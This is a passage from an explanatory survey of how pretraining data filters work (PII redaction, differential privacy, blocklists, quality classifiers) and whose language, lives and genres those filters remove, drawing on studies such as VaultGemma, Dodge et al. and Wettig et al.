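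Adding personal information also made models leak more of the addresses already in their training data. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models, starting with a tenth of the addresses and adding another tenth each time. When the model chose randomly among likely tokens, addresses in the first tenth leaked up to 7.5 times as often after the others were added. The total leaked rose from 57 with half the addresses to 283 with all of them.

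The order of training also matters. Some addresses did not leak soon after the model saw them, but did after it trained on more text with overlapping words, such as the same first name. These made up as much as a third of memorized addresses. The team found 177 such cases across repeated runs. When they removed the later text that overlapped with the names in those addresses and retrained the models, only 10 of the 177 still leaked.

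These results support removing personal information on a large scale, because having less of it in the corpus also protects people whose details the filter misses. They are less reassuring about individual removal requests, which protect the person who asks but may expose someone else. All of the experiments used fine-tuning and email addresses, so the size of the effect in pretraining is unknown.

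### Details that identify someone without naming them

A pattern can find a phone number, but it can't detect a combination of details that fits only one person. Suppose a blogger writes that she is the only vet on a small island, has twins and lost an arm in a ferry accident. Anyone on the island would know who wrote the post, but it contains no name or number, so a trained name recogniser would miss it too.

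Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, tested a related weakness with 5,000 invented medical records. They added records for 100 more patients, each taking a drug with a made-up name, and included each of these records between 1 and 64 times. Before fine-tuning models on the data, they used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a trained recogniser, to replace names, addresses and other standard identifiers. The models still learned to predict the made-up drugs from the rest of the record, about as well as models trained on the original text. Redaction may have broken the link between a patient's name and the drug, but someone who knew the patient's other conditions and medicines could still find out about the drug.

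The researchers had more success when they asked a language model to rewrite each record and replace any rare detail that might identify the patient. In one example, the rewrite changed the patient's name, address and birth date, and replaced the made-up drug with a real one. Models trained on these rewrites leaked less than models trained on ordinary paraphrases and did better on the medical prediction tests.

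This approach reduces variety because it deliberately replaces unusual details. In the blogger's case, a rewrite might turn the island vet into a vet in an ordinary town. Zhao and colleagues tested their models on typical records and did not measure how this affected the models' knowledge of rare diseases or unusual lives.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any single record, so it doesn't require anyone to identify the sensitive parts. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible trained models. A training method is differentially private if

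P(the result is in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(the result is in S, given D′) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the bound fails. With ε = 2, including a record makes any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from that allowance.

The usual method changes how the model learns from each training example. It calculates each example's gradient, the change to the weights that would improve the model's prediction, and scales down any gradient above a set size. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise. The size limit keeps any single example from changing the model much, and the noise helps hide the change it does make.

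In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used this method at Google to pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model with ε of at most 2. To limit the effect of the noise, they trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, for a total of some 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through a 13-trillion-token corpus. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or close copies, while every earlier and later Gemma model that they tested and that was trained without differential privacy had memorized some text.

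VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. Repeated sequences count as separate records, and Google sampled some documents up to seven times. In general, the bound for k copies of a sequence uses k × ε, so seven copies would have an ε of 14. Since e^14 is about 1.2 million, that guarantee means very little, although the real protection may be much better. An address that appears on thousands of pages has even less formal protection. Differential privacy therefore works best alongside deduplication and redaction. Google also filtered some personal information out of VaultGemma's corpus.

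The loss in performance is large. The first three rows of the table come from Google's tests, and the last three from Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, who had each model write encyclopedia articles from their titles. A second model split the articles into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
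|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims, articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims, articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Correct claims, random older articles | 22.0% | 26.6% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma was roughly as capable as GPT-2, which came out in 2019. Its result is especially poor for Wikipedia science articles created after 2020. VaultGemma had probably trained on these articles and GPT-2 could not have, but the two scored about the same.

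Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without added noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With enough noise to bring ε to 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. The dataset was very small, though, and noise does less damage when a model trains on huge batches. VaultGemma learned some facts with a much stricter ε.

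In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles with and without differential privacy. The private versions spread their probability over more possible next tokens, as measured by the exponential of the entropy. But some of that probability went to wrong answers, and the private models tended to repeat the same false claims, so the wider spread did not mean more useful variety.

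The method has similar drawbacks in fine-tuning. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, it protected the made-up drug names even when a record appeared 64 times, but the models learned less about medicine than those trained with most other methods. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that it lost most of the gains from fine-tuning. They got better results by penalising a model trained on half the data whenever it became much more confident about a token than a model trained on the other half. This reduced memorization almost to the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance, but it offers no guarantee like that of differential privacy.

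### What the filters remove by mistake

The best evidence on mistaken redaction comes from Subramani and colleagues, who used a hand-checked sample to estimate how many of their detectors' matches in the whole Pile were genuine.

| Type | Matches | Estimated genuine | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
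| Phone numbers without a country code | 1.28 million | 0.28 million | 22% |
| Phone numbers starting with +1 | 0.17 million | 0.03 million | 17% |

Redacting every match would remove about 8.3 million strings that are not personal information, nearly a third of the total. One example is 2147483647, the largest whole number that many computer programs can store. It has ten digits and starts with 214, an area code for Dallas, so it looks like a phone number. The detectors have rules to exclude book and part numbers, but they still flag many other numbers by mistake. The researchers checked only what the detectors had flagged, so it is unknown how much personal information the detectors missed.

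An older set of detectors did even worse on phone numbers, and almost none of its matches were genuine. Subramani and colleagues say Dolma's developers used those detectors, although Soldaini and colleagues say patterns can find phone numbers with high precision. If the results for the Pile also hold for Dolma, most of its redacted "phone numbers" were something else. On Reddit, one such mistake would delete a whole post, so a long story about repairing a tractor could be lost because it included a ten-digit part number. This is an inference, since neither team reports how many Reddit posts were lost this way.

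Protection also varies between countries and languages. Subramani and colleagues' phone detectors cover only North American formats, so they offer little protection to someone in Nigeria or India. Luo and colleagues found that when the prompt gave strong cues, email addresses leaked more often in languages written in the Latin alphabet, because names in those languages look more like the addresses. Using five-word prompts, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (*The Model's Language Matters*, 2025) extracted over 8,000 different passages from a small Italian model but fewer than 1,000 from an English one. But each language had its own base model, so the gap may not be due to language alone.

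Name recognisers are likely to have a similar problem. A recogniser trained mostly on English news may miss a Yoruba or Tamil name and leave it in the data, or mistake an ordinary word in another dialect for a name and delete it. The published results for Dolma and FineWeb can't show how often this happens, because neither corpus was filtered with a name recogniser.

The loss of blogs, forums and first-person writing is also mostly inferred. Soldaini and colleagues' figure of 0.001% shows that they removed very little of Dolma's text by deleting whole web pages for privacy, but not which kinds of page they deleted. Pages with six or more contact details probably include company directories, but also club newsletters and archived mailing lists in which people talk to one another. Safety filters can add to the loss, since private details are grounds for rejecting an entire page under the strictest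 rubrics. As with other filters, the usual benchmarks probably wouldn't reveal a loss of personal writing.

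## Whose language and whose lives do the filters remove most?

A filter can remove writing by a group of people or writing about them. Deleting a forum post in AAL makes the dialect scarcer in the corpus. If a filter removes a news report on same-sex marriage, the model has less text about gay people to learn from, whoever wrote it. It is harder to measure how much of a group's own writing is lost, because few web pages come with information about who wrote them. Researchers rely on clues such as dialect, location and authors' descriptions of themselves, which can be misleading.

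### Dialect and the C4 blocklist

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with and without its blocklist. To sort documents by dialect, they used a detector that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets. Those researchers had used US census data to link words in the tweets to the racial and ethnic makeup of the areas the tweets came from. The detector estimates how likely a document is to belong to each of four categories: AAL, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English and other varieties. Dodge and colleagues counted each document under its most likely category.

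| Most likely variety | Documents the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| AAL | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The blocklist includes a racial slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves without hostility, which probably explains part of the gap.

AAL was already scarce in C4 before the blocklist was applied, so the blocklist is not the main reason for the shortage. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same detector on C4 with and without the blocklist, and found 280,604 AAL documents with it and 447,032 without it. That is a loss of 37%, close to Dodge and colleagues' figure, but the share of AAL fell only from 0.11% to 0.07%. C4's other rules may have contributed. C4 kept only pages that a language identifier scored as at least 99% likely to be English, and Deas and colleagues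 found that language identifiers tend to give AAL lower scores. Much of the shortage may also come from the web itself, since people use AAL more in conversation than on web pages.

### How much AAL is left

Deas and colleagues measured the share of AAL in 12 open corpora, using samples for the largest. The table shows eight of them.

| Corpus | Documents the detector classed as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
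| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb (used for Falcon) | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The top-ranked corpus, RedPajama-v2, is a pool of web text that leaves most of the filtering to its users, while the bottom-ranked one, FineWeb-Edu, has one of the strictest filters. Most of these corpora differ in their sources as well as their filters, so the ranking alone doesn't prove that filtering caused the differences. Comparing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu gives clearer evidence, because FineWeb-Edu consists of the FineWeb pages that a classifier rated as educational. AAL is about thirty times rarer in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb. Deas and colleagues treat FineWeb-Edu as a baseline because it wasn't designed to represent everyday language, but developers train general-purpose models on text selected this way.

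All of these figures depend on the detector, which makes many mistakes. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of AAL, all with some linguistics training, read 1,054 C4 texts that it had picked out. The readers found features of AAL in 45% of the texts to which the detector gave a 50% to 60% probability of being AAL, but in only 23% of those to which it gave more than 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of rappers such as Lil Wayne, which contain words common in AAL tweets but no AAL sentences.

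The true share of AAL in these corpora could therefore be less than half of what the table shows, unless the detector also misses a lot of it. The same problem affects the finding that the blocklist removed 42% of AAL documents, because some of those documents were probably keyword lists, and removing them did AAL speakers no harm.

Grammar gives better evidence that the blocklist removes genuine AAL. Deas and colleagues used a second tool to look for 17 grammatical features, such as the habitual "be" in "he be driving" and the missing "is" in "he running". The blocklist made every feature less frequent, and the missing "is", which had been the most common, became much less common. The blocklist therefore changed both the amount and the kinds of AAL in the corpus. Deas and colleagues suggest this could affect some AAL speakers more than others, because usage varies with region and class.

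### Do newer filters also disfavour AAL?

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters, including language identifiers, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers. They took equal numbers of documents from RedPajama-v2 that the detector classed as AAL and as White Mainstream English. The latter is their name for the variety associated with White Americans and found on sites such as Wikipedia. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAL documents lower scores on average. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were quality classifiers that used Wikipedia as their reference set.

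This result is weaker than it looks because the test used only documents that the detector classified with at least 80% confidence, and in C4 readers had confirmed AAL in less than a third of the texts it labelled AAL at that level. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAL" documents in the test were something else, such as lists of rappers' names, which a quality filter is meant to score low. The AAL documents were also about a third shorter on average, and many quality classifiers give higher scores to longer pages.

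In a second test, Deas and colleagues avoided the detector's worst mistakes by scoring text from known sources of AAL: transcripts of conversations with AAL speakers, tweets, and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts higher than both other sources, and 12 scored the tweets higher than the lyrics. Most filters therefore seem to penalise natural AAL speech less than song lyrics. But few such transcripts are available online, so they think the choice of sources may affect the amount of AAL in a corpus more than the choice of filter. Neither test compared the same passage in AAL and in mainstream English, so neither could separate the effect of dialect from that of subject and length.

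### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Comparing texts of the same kind makes it easier to see whether a filter favours some writers over others. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) did this in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* with newspapers written by US high school students. They rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools. They matched 968 of the schools to official statistics on each school and its area.

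Larger schools had higher average scores, as did schools in richer, more urban or better educated areas. Each difference remained when the researchers controlled for the others. The table shows how the differences add up by applying the researchers' estimates to the gap between two invented schools. Scores range from 0 to 100.

| How the second school differs from the first | Difference in average score |
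|---|---|
| Its county is entirely urban instead of entirely rural | +6.9 |
| 60% of local adults have degrees instead of 20% | +2.4 |
| Local homes cost eight times as much | +3.0 |
| It has four times as many students | +1.2 |
| Total | +13.5 |

A gap of this size can double an article's chance of being kept under GPT-3's random selection rule. If a typical article from the first school scores 20, its chance is 0.5%. A typical article from the second school would then score 33.5, and its chance would be 1.0%.

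Most schools differ much less than these two, and the factors the researchers measured explain only 14% of the variation in scores between schools. The subject of an article has a larger effect. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points. The comparison between schools did not control for subject or length, so rural students may score lower because they write shorter articles or cover different subjects, rather than because of how they use English.

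The pattern plausibly comes from the classifier's reference set, which includes Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that Wikipedia has fewer editors from rural areas and covers those areas less. They also report that 71% of Reddit users in 2016 were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. In an open copy of GPT-3's Reddit-linked pages, 1% of websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest suppliers were British and American news organisations. A student newspaper that imitates the *Washington Post* will therefore resemble this collection more than one that covers local events such as the county fair.

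The classifier's scores don't track other judgements of quality very well, which weakens the defence that the filter favours richer schools because they produce better journalism. It scored articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets about the same. When Gururangan and colleagues ran it on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with examiners' marks but differed greatly by essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored far higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, which tended to describe personal experiences.

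The sample includes only schools that used one company's website template, and it leaves out areas where the typical home costs over $1 million. The researchers knew each school's location but not who wrote each article, so their results describe places rather than individual students.

### What website owners say about themselves

Many websites have an "about" page on which the owner says who they are. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected these pages from 10.3 million English-language websites in Common Crawl. The researchers extracted each site's main topic and location and, for individuals, the roles they gave themselves, such as "designer" or "mother". They then took another page from each site at random and ran ten filters on it, six for quality and four for identifying English.

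Developers use different thresholds, so the researchers looked at two extremes, one where a classifier removes only the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and one where it keeps only the highest-scoring 10%. If scores were unrelated to role, each role would lose 10% of its pages in the first case and keep 10% in the second.

| Reference set | Roles that lose most | Roles that keep most |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | Home inspector (33%), realtor (24%) | Correspondent (38%), game developer (37%) |
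| Reddit-linked pages | Home inspector (31%), residential specialist (27%) | Game developer (43%), game designer (39%) |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Quilter (25%), home inspector (24%) | Correspondent (32%), mayor (30%) |
| Wikipedia | Wedding planner (21%), home inspector (20%) | Laureate (35%), soprano (33%) |

The classifiers favour the subjects their reference sets cover. Reddit users link to many pages about games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles about music. A classifier with a Wikipedia reference set removes 20% of the pages of women who call themselves "momma" and about the same share of dental assistants' pages.

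Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower with all five model-based quality filters, though the relationship was weak. Pages by people in the roles the filters favoured scored even higher when they used more of the role's typical vocabulary, but using such vocabulary didn't raise scores for people in the least favoured roles, and with some filters it went with lower ones. The filtered data may therefore contain less of the language that inspectors or crafters use on the job, which could matter to someone who wants to use a model trained on it for that work.

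Every filter favoured individuals' pages over organisations', although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. MassiveWeb's rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Organisations publish more product lists and other short, repetitive pages, but nearly all the filters still favoured individuals when the researchers compared sites on the same topic. Filters may still remove particular kinds of personal writing, but fears that they remove it in general need some qualification.

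Location mattered most for the filters that identify English. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Sites from Eastern Asia are often about industrial products, a topic that scores badly everywhere, but pages from Asia still had the lowest English scores when Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic. One reason they found is that the filters sometimes mistake English text for another language when it contains Asian names of people, places or products. Another is that some pages mix languages, for instance by following each English paragraph with a Chinese translation, and a filter that gives the whole page one score may reject the English along with the rest. A country's wealth was not significantly related to its pages' scores.

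These losses add to an existing imbalance. In a sample of C4 pages, Dodge and colleagues found that for every 10,000 pages hosted in the United States, about 340 were hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria. All four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many people there use foreign servers, so the real imbalance is probably smaller, and we can't tell from these figures how much of it filtering caused.

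Lucy and colleagues did not study race or gender, because fewer people state them on such pages and guessing would cause errors. They also tested each filter separately. Every page in their collection had already passed a loose check for English, so the results exclude people whose English failed it.

### Writing about gay people and women

Filters can also remove pages because of the people they mention. Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 documents that C4's blocklist had excluded and grouped them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others covered medicine, religion, law, politics and infant care.

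They then looked at 22 sets of words for identities, such as "Muslim", "Black" and "gay". Words for sexual orientations had the strongest association with removal. The researchers read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". In that sample, 22% of the documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the removed pages were therefore the kind the blocklist was meant to catch, but a substantial minority were not, including pages about same-sex marriage and dating. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much.

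Stranisci and Hardmeier compared mentions of men and women. They matched the people named in their Common Crawl sentences to entries in Wikidata, a public database that records gender, birthplace and occupation. They classed people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, as "post-colonial". The table shows the share of mentions that each of seven filters removed.

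| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
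| Quality classifier (Reddit-linked pages) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The C4 blocklist removed nearly twice as large a share of mentions of women as of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that safety filters systematically worsen women's underrepresentation. The effect is fairly consistent in direction, but its impact on the corpus is small. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering, and the blocklist would reduce that to 21.2%.

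The quality classifiers had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Filtering with the Reddit-based classifier would raise women's share of mentions to 24.7%, because it would remove more mentions of men than of women. But it would also remove about eight times as many mentions of women as the blocklist does. So whether filtering is bad for women's representation depends on whether representation is measured by their share of the text or by the amount of text about them. Stranisci and Hardmeier don't explain why the quality classifiers removed more mentions of men, but they point out that it can't be a side effect of removing harmful text, since these classifiers kept most of it.

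Occupations explain part of the difference between men and women. Among men, the occupations the safety filters removed most were also the most common ones, such as actor and politician. Among Western women, the filters removed pornographic actor most, although it was not among the five most common occupations, so some of the gap comes from deliberately removing pornography. The study also covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it can't show what happens to writing about ordinary women.

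### Writing about transgender people

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, also searched for terms for gender identities and nationalities. They tested C4's blocklist, the hate-speech list, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from abusive communities that Reddit had banned. They found 72,659 Common Crawl sentences that at least one of the four flagged. The table shows the share of these that each filter flagged.

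| Filter | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hate-speech list | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.5% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Among the pretraining filters, only the blocklist shows a large gap for women or transgender people. The study found other large gaps in guardrails, but these are models that screen a finished assistant's conversations and do not affect its pretraining corpus.

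Even the blocklist's gap is hard to interpret, because the calculation leaves out every sentence that no filter flagged. The blocklist does not remove 76.8% of all sentences about transgender people. It may not even remove a larger share of them than of other sentences. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 1,000 | 1,000 |
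| Sentences that at least one filter flags | 40 | 100 |
| Sentences that the blocklist flags | 30 | 50 |
| Blocklist's share of flagged sentences | 75% | 50% |
| Blocklist's share of all sentences | 3% | 5% |

By the study's measure, the blocklist affects the first group more, but it removes more of the second group's sentences. Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier test, which used all mentions, found a gap in the same direction for women. There is no such check for transgender people, but a list of mostly sexual words probably affects them more, given Dodge and colleagues' findings on gay people.

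The regional results are even weaker. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, but the set had only 9,975 sentences for all regions together, and few for some regions. Such a high figure may reflect many near-identical sentences, such as copies of one advert, rather than how people generally write about the region.

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged. One came from a film review that mentioned a drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. Another, which Dolma's classifier had flagged, explained how doctors examine a wart.

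The 88.5% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much of the text these filters remove is harmless. The researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, which are likely to be borderline. The students also saw only single sentences, and a harmless sentence can come from a pornographic page. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but because both chose to keep most sentences, their agreement is only moderate after correcting for chance. Two students also can't represent the range of people the sentences describe.

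### When the missing text is itself demeaning

Some web text that looks like AAL comes from people or programs imitating it. Removing that text is not a loss to AAL speakers, because a model that learned from it might reproduce a caricature. Readers in Deas and colleagues' study judged that 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and others were posts by companies that used slang to sell products. At least 12% of the documents that the detector had classed as AAL shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but not a good guide to how most people talk.

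The readers considered 28.9% of the AAL texts in C4 inappropriate for a language model to write, and thought that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Both rates were higher for texts that the blocklist had removed, so the blocklist partly worked as intended. But the readers rarely agreed on which texts were at fault. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.19 for inappropriate texts and −0.02 for stereotypes. These native speakers objected to many of the texts, but they disagreed too much for their judgments to support a rule about which ones to delete.

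A model can also benefit from reading text that would be unsuitable for it to write. An assistant that has seen little AAL may misunderstand a user who writes in it, even if that user would rather get answers in mainstream English. Deas and colleagues cite Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), who found that African American users preferred chatbots that did not use AAL. These are reasons to keep AAL in the corpus and control the model's style later, but they don't justify keeping everything a detector labels as AAL. Deas and colleagues recommend choosing sources carefully with the help of AAL speakers.

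Some people would also rather not be in the corpus, and they benefit when a filter deletes their pages. Lucy and colleagues note that website owners may not have agreed to let companies train models on their work.

### What reaches the model

Dodge and colleagues wrote that removing text by and about minorities would make models perform poorly on such text, but did not train a model to test this. They did find one direct effect on Google's T5, which was trained on C4. Google also built T5's token vocabulary from the filtered text, where "sex" was so rare that T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex".

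In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models on versions of C4 from which they had removed documents that Perspective rated as toxic. Filtering made the models write less toxic text by Perspective's own measure, but it also made them worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects, including AAL. Human raters also often disagreed with Perspective when it gave high toxicity scores to text from strongly detoxified models.

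Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar loss with other methods. They took GPT-2, an already pretrained model, and made it less toxic by training it further on non-toxic text or by steering or screening its output. The model got worse at handling AAL and prompts that mentioned minority identities. They attribute this to the data used to train toxicity classifiers, in which dialect and identity words often appear in examples people labelled toxic. The same fault could affect a pretraining filter that uses such a classifier, but their experiments did not test one.

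Both studies are about toxicity, so they don't show whether quality classifiers, which remove far more text, cause the same loss. It is also unclear whether enough AAL remains for a model to learn it. If every document that the detector classed as AAL were 1,000 words long, Dolma would contain about 3.1 billion words of AAL and FineWeb-Edu about 16 million. If the detector is as unreliable on these corpora as it was on C4, the true amounts are probably less than half of that. A billion words might be enough for a model to learn the dialect well, but 16 million may not be.

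## What happens to fiction, conversation and other informal writing?

How much AAL a model is trained on depends partly on whether filters keep conversation. Filters also affect how much joking, fan fiction and arguing about football stays in the training data, whoever wrote it. Genre is easier to study than authorship because a page's genre is usually clear from its text.

### Sorting pages by topic and format

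In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) gave each page in a corpus one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The topic is what the page is about, and the format is its style, purpose and origin. A chapter from a novel about a first date has the topic "social life" and the format "creative writing", which also covers short stories, poems and song lyrics. The "comment section" format includes discussion forums because language models could not reliably distinguish them from comment sections.

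The researchers had Llama 3.1 405B label 80,000 pages and trained small classifiers to imitate it. The format classifier matched the large model's labels on 92% of the pages labeled with high confidence, and on about 80% for the hardest format. The large model had low confidence on a fifth of pages, so the shares of small categories such as creative writing are approximate.

They then labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl and scored every page with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. For each classifier, they kept the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the corpus. The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last two are calculated from them and show the percentage of each category's tokens that each filter kept. If genre made no difference to the scores, each filter would keep 15% of every category.

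| | Share before | Share after FineWeb-Edu | Share after DCLM | Kept by FineWeb-Edu | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 10% | 43% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 8% | 22% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 11% | 17% |
| Transcripts of speech | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% | 10% | 31% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2% | 9% |
| Encyclopedic articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 63% | 29% |
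| Topic: entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 3% | 16% |
| Topic: games | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% | 3% | 24% |
| Topic: science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% | 58% | 31% |

### Why the two filters differ

FineWeb-Edu's filter reduced the share of every informal category in the table, while DCLM's increased all of them except user reviews. DCLM's filter nearly tripled the share of creative writing but still discarded more than half of the creative writing in the corpus. The developers of both filters normally keep only about a tenth of the text, so the real losses are probably larger.

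The difference plausibly comes from what each classifier learned to score highly. FineWeb-Edu's classifier predicts ratings of how useful a page is for teaching schoolchildren, and a good short story may introduce no ideas from the curriculum. Other educational rubrics are similar. *propella-1* (2026), which describes a tool for labelling training documents, puts pure entertainment in the lowest category for educational value, along with legal boilerplate.

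DCLM's classifier learned from assistants' answers and Reddit explanations, which are conversational and often address the reader directly. Collections of instructions also tend to include requests for stories and poems. Even a few of these could raise the scores of creative writing, because the classifier favours text that is more common in its reference set than on the web. Wettig and colleagues did not test these explanations.

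The DCLM selection kept more fiction and conversation, but its mix of formats was less even overall. The effective number of formats, calculated from the published shares, was 14.6 before filtering, 13.6 after FineWeb-Edu and 12.7 after DCLM. DCLM removed most product pages, listings and company announcements. The effective number of topics fell from 21.2 to 15.3 with FineWeb-Edu and to 18.9 with DCLM. The measure gives stories and product pages equal weight, though people who worry about variety probably care more about losing stories.

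### How much of the benefit comes from genre

A quality filter changes the balance of genres and picks particular pages within each one. To separate these effects, Wettig and colleagues built corpora with the same topic and format shares as each filter's selection but chose the pages within each category at random. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on about 29 billion tokens of each corpus. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks and perplexity on held-out text from the 200-billion-token corpus.

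| Training text | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 51.6% | 12.1 |
| Pages chosen by FineWeb-Edu | 54.2% | 14.7 |
| Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's shares | 53.8% | 12.9 |
| Pages chosen by DCLM | 55.1% | 14.0 |
| Random pages in DCLM's shares | 52.8% | 12.5 |

Copying the proportions of subjects and genres in FineWeb-Edu reproduced 84% of its benchmark gain, while doing the same for DCLM reproduced 35%. Much of what FineWeb-Edu's filter measures as quality is therefore a preference for certain subjects and genres, such as science over entertainment. DCLM's filter gains more from choosing particular pages within a genre.

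The rise in perplexity shows that both filters made the models worse at predicting typical web text. On average, the FineWeb-Edu model gave the correct next token 18% less probability than the model trained on random pages did, and the DCLM model gave it 14% less. Perplexity was bound to rise somewhat, because only the random pages had the same mix of genres as the test text. Nearly a quarter of the test text is product pages, listings, spam, legal notices and incomplete pages, which few people want a model to imitate. The average doesn't show how well the models predict fiction, and perplexity doesn't measure how varied their own writing is.

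Pages picked at random in the same category proportions as each filter's selection raised perplexity much less than the filter itself did. Most of the increase therefore came from how the filter chose pages within each category, which the table of shares can't show. A filter could increase the share of creative writing while keeping only a few kinds of it. Wettig and colleagues have published the corpus with its labels and quality scores, so anyone could check which stories the filters keep.

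### Which kinds of text the model predicts worse

Penedo and colleagues compared 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu by measuring their perplexity on many kinds of text.

| Test text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets classed as AAL | 247 | 575 |
| Tweets classed as White-aligned English | 99 | 192 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
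| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Wikipedia articles on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Research preprints | 32.3 | 23.4 |

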